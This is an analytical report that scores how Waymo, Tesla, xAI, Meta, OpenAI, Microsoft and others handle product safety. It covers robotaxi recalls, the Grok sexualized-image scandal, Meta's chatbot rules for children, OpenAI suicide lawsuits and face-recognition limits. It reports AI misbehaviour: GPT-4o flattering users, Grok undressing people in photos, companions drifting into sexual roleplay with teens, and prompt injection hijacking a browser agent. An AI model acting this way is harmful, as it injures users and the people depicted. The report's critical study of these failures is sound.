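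Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, found the consistency across cities encouraging, in a comment that Waymo (2026) published with an earlier update. But Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Independent researchers can at least check the work, since Waymo publishes the underlying data and its staff have published the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

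The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble recently.

### Waymo's recalls and investigations

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports. Waymo had already paused freeway rides, but the problem came back after it resumed them later in the year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no injuries.

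On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." It cited three taxis that had entered a closed section of Route 101 and another that had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but also stopped freeway rides in every other state, where the DMV has no authority.

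Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, although The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. One recall is for cars that failed to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other is for a problem with closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on a permanent fix.

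In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, and noted that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

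These failures are consistent with the crash figures, since a car can pass many school buses illegally without hitting a child, even though the law exists to prevent that risk. But Waymo's safety case should have covered construction zones and school buses, and the company twice declared a problem fixed when it wasn't. Outsiders know about these failures because schools, police and regulators could see the cars. If a frontier developer's safeguard failed in the same way, the public might never hear about it.

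### Tesla's record

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it had run into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Crashes had continued after the recall, so NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall was adequate, as it later did with Waymo.

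In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, over reports that the system ran red lights and turned into oncoming traffic. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's account in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Tesla did not comment at the time but updated the software that week. In June 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* reported that the driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance, but his statement doesn't establish that the system was on or at fault.

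In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had bent down to find a dropped phone. His car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury held Tesla one third responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the other $200 million was punitive. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that the driver alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator and accepted responsibility. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

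The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on a road it wasn't designed for. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order changes, had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads. Tesla mostly let drivers decide where to use Autopilot, whereas a driverless taxi in California has to stay within the limits in its permit.

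In December 2025 California's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," and threatened to suspend Tesla's sales license for 30 days. Tesla replied that no customer had complained. In February 2026 the DMV dropped the threat because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

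Tesla's main defense is its own crash data. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, against a national average of one per 702,000 miles. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent. If people crashed once every 2 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, a system used only on highways would look four times safer than ordinary street driving, even if it drove no better than a person. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and a human often takes over before Autopilot makes a serious mistake. Waymo's comparison avoids most of these problems.

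Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began removing these monitors from some cars in January 2026. Texas had no permit system like California's when the service started. In October NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that the taxis speed in active school zones, a problem the agency estimated could affect about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Outsiders can't easily judge the service because, at Tesla's request, NHTSA withheld descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information through at least early 2026, while Waymo's are public.

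### Zoox and NVIDIA

Zoox's taxi has no steering wheel, so the company needed an exemption from federal vehicle standards, which NHTSA granted for demonstrations in August 2025. Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas the next month. Earlier that year, one of its taxis had collided with a car there after wrongly predicting where the car would go. Zoox paused its driverless service, updated the software, recalled 270 vehicles and then resumed. In December it recalled 332 because some had crossed the center line near intersections. Zoox responded quickly to these early problems, but it has driven far less than Waymo, so we can't yet conclude much from its crash rate.

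NVIDIA supplies chips and software to carmakers, including the Level 2 system in a recent Mercedes-Benz. It has had outside certifiers assess parts of its platform and publishes reports on its safety methods. The carmaker decides when to launch and handles any recall, so there is little public evidence of what NVIDIA would do if its software proved dangerous.

### The scores

For Tesla, the table covers driver assistance, which far more people use than the robotaxis.

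| Question | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, compelled | Partly, voluntary | Yes, compelled | Partly, voluntary |
| Thresholds | Yes, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Unknown | Unknown |
| Condition for withholding | Yes, compelled | Partly, compelled | Yes, compelled | Partly, compelled |
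| Responsibility and resources | Yes, voluntary | Unknown | Partly, voluntary | Unknown |
| Public reporting | Yes, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary |
| Outsiders | Yes, compelled | Yes, compelled | Yes, compelled | Yes, voluntary |
| Total out of 7 | 6.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 4 to 6 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Without compelled measures | 3.5 of 4 | 2 to 3 of 5 | 1 to 3 of 4 | 2 to 5 of 6 |

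Waymo gets "yes" for thresholds because it has published the kinds of criteria a release must meet, and for responsibility because its safety board reviews releases. It gets "partly" for safeguards because it uses those criteria to decide whether a version is ready, but they don't specify which extra safeguards apply at each level of risk. Waymo and Zoox get "yes" for withholding because of the permit system, while Tesla and NVIDIA get "partly" because driver assistance is subject only to recall law.

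Tesla's rating of "partly" on thresholds is generous. Full Self-Driving locks out drivers who ignore a set number of warnings, so Tesla has a written limit and a safeguard tied to it. But the limit applies to the driver's behavior, and Tesla has not published a crash rate at which it would withdraw the software. Meta's settlement terms received the same rating for the same reason.

Even so, Tesla scores higher than the 2.5 Meta received for Instagram's teen feed before the settlement. Most of the difference comes from measures NHTSA compelled. Excluding compelled measures, the scores are much closer, at 2 to 3 out of 5 for Tesla and 2 out of 6 for Meta.

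Waymo has the best score of any product so far, and its voluntary measures are good. Google doesn't run Waymo, so it can't take credit for either. A robotaxi company could lose its permits and customers within weeks of a serious accident, as Cruise did. Waymo therefore has strong commercial reasons to be careful, which Google may not have with a frontier model.

### What Tesla's score can show about xAI

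Tesla and xAI have mostly different engineers, products and regulators, so only the decisions that Musk made personally are relevant here. If a Tesla engineer misjudged how well a camera works in fog, we would learn nothing from that about how xAI tests whether a model will help users with weapons.

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, and the Washington Post later reported, from interviews with former employees, that Musk had insisted on this over the objections of some engineers. Musk thought cameras alone would be safer, because radar and cameras sometimes disagree and the car then needs a way to choose between them. In December 2025 he said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the traffic, although texting while driving is illegal in most states. These examples suggest that he is willing to accept risks that some of his engineers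 oppose or that most states prohibit.

In a 2016 plan for Tesla, Musk also argued that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" of partial autonomy for fear of bad press or lawsuits, because he believed it was already safer than a person driving alone. Waymo makes a milder version of this argument, citing a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument works only if the system really is safer and many people are already dying in ways it could prevent. Engineered pandemics cause no comparable number of deaths for a frontier model to reduce. Musk could therefore rush a driving system and still hold back a model he thought might help someone start an epidemic.

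His record on AI somewhat supports that possibility. In 2024 he backed a California bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks, though most of the industry opposed it. xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU code in 2025. Neither step required xAI to give up a product it wanted to release, so they are weaker evidence than a decision that did.

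The difference in outside control is more worrying. Tesla made some of its most important changes, such as strengthening driver warnings and dropping "Autopilot" from its California advertising, only after pressure from regulators. No US agency can order a recall of xAI's models as NHTSA can for cars. Shareholders also have less power over xAI. Musk holds about 84 percent of the votes at SpaceX and 20 percent at Tesla, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so overruling him would be harder at SpaceX.

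Tesla's score is therefore weak evidence against xAI. If the two companies merged, later decisions about the cars would be direct evidence about the company that makes xAI's models. The merger would not make the earlier crashes stronger evidence, because Musk already ran Tesla when they happened.

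## Chatbots and image generators sold to the public

The safety frameworks cover the models behind ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI, but not most of the harms that users of these products complain about. For example, xAI's framework limits how often Grok may answer dangerous biology questions, but not how often it may edit photographs to undress people. A company can therefore follow its framework fully and still release an app that harms people.

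### From the severe-risk tests to the app

The December 30, 2025 edition of xAI's framework describes how the company tests Grok for severe risks. xAI uses hacking exercises and public question sets on virology, laboratory protocols and other hazardous knowledge. It also has its own set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions, and will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. Another test measures how often the model lies under pressure, which must be less than half the time.

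After a model passes, xAI builds it into an app and makes further choices about how it behaves and who can use it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers many of these choices. The nonprofit, which reviews technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17.

| Choice | What xAI did | What the severe-risk tests don't measure |
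|---|---|---|
| Persona | Offered companion characters for romantic and sexual roleplay | Whether users become dependent on a character |
| Memory | Let Grok draw on a user's earlier conversations | Whether problems build up over weeks |
| Age checks | Asked for an age in the app, where users could lie, and did not ask on the website | Who is using the model |
| Image editing | Let users alter photographs of other people | What the pictures show |
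| Notifications | Invited users back to their companions, sometimes to continue sexual scenarios | Whether people can stop using the app |

Some of these problems appear only after long use. Grok had one companion for teenagers, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began answering in the voices of the adult companions and gave teenagers access to sexual roleplay.

Personas can also change behavior that xAI's framework tests for. xAI lists sycophancy, or excessive flattery, among the tendencies that could make a model harder to control, though it sets no threshold. Yet it instructed Ani, an anime-style companion, to be possessive and extremely jealous, according to source code that the Washington Post obtained. Testing ordinary Grok wouldn't show how Ani behaves, and xAI doesn't promise to repeat its tests for each character.

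OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had launched the update because standard tests and user trials looked good, even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made the flattery worse. A severe-risk test would not have caught the problem, because the update made ChatGPT more agreeable without improving its abilities in areas such as biology.

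### The Grok image scandal

People could use Grok's image tools through a chatbot inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account, which replied in public. The @Grok account had been able to edit photographs since about April 2025. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. This timeline comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the fullest official account of the scandal.

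Within days, users were asking Grok to put women and girls in bikinis or remove their clothes, and @Grok was posting the results publicly. xAI told the commissioner that it began investigating on December 28. That day the account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, aged about 12 to 16, in sexualized clothing. Two days later xAI updated its safety framework, which doesn't mention sexual images or child users.

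The companies had assessed some of the risks beforehand. X's privacy assessment covered an older image model and didn't include the current one, Grok Imagine, until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, because it considered the account only "an alternative means of access" to existing features. It rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes as a low risk.

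By that reasoning, a product can become more dangerous without any change to its model. A picture made in the app stays private unless the user shares it, but a picture that @Grok posts in a thread is visible to everyone who can see the thread. The button also put the editing tool next to millions of photographs of strangers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January, called the misuse "all too predictable."

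### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8, and used AI to help classify them. It counted 12,995 as sexualized, or 65 percent, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that the sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. If the sample was random, sampling error alone means the true figure for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

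Other researchers' estimates were lower but still very large. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which covers an earlier week, found that 53 percent of about 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Google's Gemini classified 2 percent as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but not all of those people were scantily dressed.

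The larger uncertainty is what the images showed. The CCDH didn't say how many people had agreed to the edits, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves. "Sexualized" is also broader than "illegal." *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, a stronger claim than the CCDH made. Elon Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, which could be true even if the CCDH's count is right. Even if the CCDH overestimated tenfold, Grok would still have made about 300,000 sexualized images in eleven days.

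### Warnings and staffing at xAI

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of The Washington Post, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. It reports that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that staff at X had trouble finding out which xAI team to tell. One person who worked on the image generator said requests to undress people were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. This is one person's estimate, but it is far above the 5 percent limit xAI set for restricted biology and chemistry questions.

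xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving.

Meanwhile, Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds." Average daily downloads of the app were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. This growth means that a quick shutdown could have been expensive, though it doesn't prove that xAI wanted the scandal.

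### xAI's fixes and its defense

xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people on January 8, and extended the block to its other versions of Grok on January 14. It also limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for the abuse. The share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 percent by mid-January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But the separate app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures than @Grok, including full nudity.

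X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but it didn't give the starting number, and xAI couldn't count the harmful images made in its app. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on Grok in June. Reuters found that Grok would sexualize people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

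xAI's main defense is that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make, and that hostile users got around its safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Some did. But AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that simple, direct requests worked too. The company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it acted promptly, reports offenders to the police and wants no such material on its services. It has since improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing.

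### Investigations and lawsuits over Grok

Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law by using people's images to make sexualized deepfakes without valid consent. The commissioner also called the response too slow, because the first technical blocks came more than ten days after X started its crisis protocol. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend Grok Imagine, but agreed to annual outside audits and a formal process for spotting privacy problems. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) notes that the commissioner cannot fine them or force them to comply.

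The other main cases are unresolved:

- **European Union.** The European Commission opened a case on January 26 into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week.
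- **United Kingdom.** The media regulator opened an investigation on January 12 and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It has made no finding on those duties. It can't investigate image generation in the separate Grok app, which the law doesn't cover, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.
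- **France.** Authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3, according to Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*. Branch contrasts this with US federal agencies, which went on adopting Grok.
- **United States.** Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. They allege that the companies left out standard safeguards to attract users and then misled the public about their fixes, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation.

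Individuals have also sued, including Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who had campaigned against AI pornography, as reported in Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January.

### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, with guidelines for staff and contractors on what chatbots were allowed to say. Under these rules, a chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and could describe a child as attractive, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

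Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked. Two weeks later it announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. In October it announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use the main Meta AI assistant.

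New Mexico alleged in a court filing that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff. Meta said the state had chosen its documents selectively.

The Meta case differs from the Grok scandal because senior people from several Meta departments approved the rule through a review process. More staff or better filters would not have helped, since a filter built to those standards would have allowed the conversations.

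### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation and that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. OpenAI denies causing his death. It said in its response that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Seven more suits followed that November.

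Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The complaints are allegations, not findings, and it can be hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, because people already in danger may be more likely to talk to a chatbot about suicide.

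On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. It introduced parental controls the next month, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behavior so it could give likely minors a more restricted version.

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It said that clinicians had helped it improve the model, and that a new version gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. A company that can measure its rate of unsatisfactory answers could set a maximum and withhold any update that exceeded it, as xAI does for biology questions.

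### When companies held features back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, citing safety testing and the danger of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the consumer market. No law required Anthropic's delay, and of the cases here, it probably cost the company involved the most.

Anthropic was also cautious with a browser extension that lets Claude click and type on websites. A malicious page can hide instructions that take over such a system. In Anthropic's tests, these attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. Anthropic therefore released the extension to only 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and waited until December to offer it to everyone on a paid plan.

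Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures such as racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google restored the feature about six months later, but excluded minors and realistic pictures of identifiable people. The pause is weaker evidence of caution, because it followed public ridicule and the fault was more embarrassing than dangerous. Google later allowed edits to photographs of real people, and *Wired* reported in December 2025 that users had got both Gemini and ChatGPT to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

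In March 2024 OpenAI announced a tool that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, but gave it to only a few partners because of the risk of impersonation. It withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it. In December 2025 it postponed an adult mode for ChatGPT to improve its estimates of users' ages first.

### Do these faults bear on catastrophic risk?

On one view, the scandals are ordinary product faults, because a company could reasonably allow nudity and still refuse to help with a bioweapon. xAI marketed Grok as more permissive than its rivals, but its framework describes separate filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, based on a list of critical steps it drew up with outside experts. Those filters could work perfectly even while Grok generated sexual images. Handling a teenager's long conversation about suicide also requires different expertise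 from handling a request for a pathogen's genetic sequence.

At xAI, the people and systems that handled the two kinds of risk overlapped, which weakens the argument. The Post said the team of two or three was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. If its sources are right, xAI relied on those few people for much of its work on severe risks too.

The methods also overlap. To limit severe risks, xAI trains Grok to refuse harmful requests, gives it written instructions, and filters requests and answers. It used similar methods against sexual images, and users defeated them. The framework also describes monitoring Grok on X as a way to spot severe risks and respond quickly. In the scandal, xAI noticed the problem but took eleven days to block it. A delay like that could be disastrous if users had found a way to get weapons instructions.

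One passage of the framework arguably covers the scandal. xAI says that it trains its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes posing "risks of severe harm to others," which could include a request to undress a child in a photograph. But the surrounding text is about mass violence and weapons, and xAI sets no threshold for other crimes, so calling the scandal a breach of the framework would read too much into the passage.

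Pressure to launch a consumer product can also affect severe-risk tests directly. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its severe-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Whether a fault in a consumer product is evidence about a company's frontier safety therefore depends on the fault's cause. The Grok scandal is relevant to xAI's frontier promises because small teams and slow responses would weaken a company's defenses against almost any risk. Meta's chatbot rules are better evidence of what its managers were willing to approve than of whether its bioweapons tests work. OpenAI's admission about long conversations matters for severe risks only if its separate biology filters also weaken in long conversations.

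### The scores

The table scores each product for American users, as of early December 2026, on the harms described here. Tests for bioweapons don't count.

| Question | Grok | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Yes, voluntary |
| Thresholds | No | Unknown | Partly, voluntary |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | No | Unknown | Partly, voluntary |
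| Condition for withholding | No | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary |
| Responsibility and resources | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary |
| Public reporting | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Yes, voluntary |
| Outsiders | Partly, voluntary | Unknown | Yes, voluntary |
| Total out of 7 | 2 | 2 to 5 | 5 |

The "no" for Grok on thresholds is an inference. xAI admitted that it couldn't count harmful images in its app, and a company can't enforce a limit on something it doesn't count. xAI gets "no" for withholding because it kept Grok Imagine running without showing that its safeguards worked. It gets "partly" for responsibility because it has been hiring safety staff since the scandal, and "partly" for outsiders because it promised Canada audits. The audits count as voluntary because the commissioner couldn't enforce the recommendation.

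Meta is rated "partly" on withholding because it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Its range is wide because little is known about the limits it now sets for its chatbots.

OpenAI gets "partly" for thresholds because it measures unsatisfactory answers and has said that bad behavior can block a launch, but it hasn't published a failure rate that would block one. It also gets "partly" on the next question because its age estimates trigger a specific set of safeguards. A board committee can delay its model releases, but it isn't clear whether the committee can also delay features such as memory. Most of these measures came after the flattery episode or the first lawsuit, so ChatGPT would have scored lower in early 2025.

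Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a published protocol for suicidal users. The law sets no limit on harm. OpenAI introduced its parental controls before the law took effect.

On paper, xAI treats severe risks more carefully than these harms. Its framework would earn at least "partly" on all seven questions, including a clear "yes" for thresholds. This comparison sets a written policy against known conduct, so the real gap may be smaller. But even in its written policy, xAI set a numerical threshold for biology questions and none for sexual images of real people, although safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers about such images.

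## Face recognition and company-wide AI rules at Microsoft and Amazon

Most of the evidence about feeds, cars and chatbots comes from lawsuits, crashes and scandals, which expose careless companies more often than careful ones. Microsoft and Amazon help correct for that bias because both restricted police use of their face recognition software in June 2020, three years before any company published a safety framework for frontier models.

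### The errors behind the limits

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guessed people's gender from photographs. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misidentified the gender of 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test and added Rekognition, which Amazon sells through its cloud service. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent, while Amazon's was 31 percent. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching faces.

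In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photos of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. People of color made up about 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches. The ACLU had used the default similarity threshold of 80 percent. Amazon replied that police should set it much higher, and later recommended 99 percent. A higher threshold would have removed many of the errors, but police could also use the default.

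The US standards institute, NIST, ran a much larger test in 2019, covering 189 algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or Black people than two white people, although the most accurate ones showed much smaller differences. Microsoft submitted its software for the test, but Amazon did not.

These differences matter most in searches of large databases. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. A search of a million photographs will then return one innocent person on average. If the rate is ten times higher for some group, a search of a million photographs of people from that group will return ten.

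Accuracy has improved greatly since then. In NIST's tests on a database of 12 million people, the best software missed the right person in 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. NEC, a Japanese company, reported a rate of 0.07 percent in 2025. But NIST still finds that false match rates differ widely between groups, and are typically much higher for older West African women than for Eastern European men. Many of the photographs in NIST's tests are also clearer than those a street camera would capture.

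### How Microsoft reviews its AI products

Microsoft introduced an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019. The second version (Microsoft, 2022) applies to every AI system the company builds. Before development starts, a product team must assess how the system could affect people and get the assessment approved. The team must update the assessment at least once a year and before each new stage of release.

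The team also sets its own release criteria. For face recognition, it might require 98 percent accuracy for every demographic group and a gap of no more than one percentage point between groups. Software that scored 99.5 percent for one group and 97 percent for another would fail both. The team would then have to reconsider the design, record any factors that justified the gap, and tell customers about the gap, but it could still release the software.

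Some products get a further review. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a "sensitive use" is one where foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, for example through cameras in public places

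An employee with responsible AI duties investigates the case with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and looks to similar cases for guidance. Harder cases have gone to a working group of an internal advisory committee, as described in Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*. The office also keeps a list of "restricted uses" subject to specific limits, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the whole program.

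Microsoft's sensitive uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 percent of the recent cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems. We can't tell from these figures how many products Microsoft changed or refused.

We know of one refusal. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition for body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. In 2019 Smith said Microsoft had declined a California agency's request to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. He expected errors to lead officers to hold innocent women and members of minorities more often. He also said Microsoft had sold face recognition to a US prison, where it considered the risks more limited.

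### Microsoft's limits on face recognition

On June 11, 2020, Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a strong national law grounded in human rights. It said it was not selling the technology to any of them at the time, so the promise cost it little immediate revenue.

Under the limits Microsoft announced in June 2022, existing customers had a year to apply for continued access and would lose it if Microsoft didn't approve their use, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft also withdrew features that guessed emotion, gender, age, smile, hair and makeup, but kept them for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

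Microsoft applied the Standard when it withdrew emotion detection. The Standard requires evidence that a system is a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve, and emotion detection lacked that evidence for reasons that more accurate software would not have fixed. Microsoft (2022) explained that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, and that it was doubtful whether a link between expressions and feelings would hold across regions and groups of people.

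Today Microsoft decides at its "sole discretion" who gets face recognition, and each customer must choose from a list of approved uses. Microsoft bans use by or for US state and local police, though the ban doesn't clearly cover federal agencies such as the FBI. It also bans police anywhere in the world from using live face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Public bodies may still use the software to find missing people, respond to life-threatening emergencies, or help prosecute or defend an adult suspect who has already been caught. In 2024 Microsoft extended its restrictions on police face recognition to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud.

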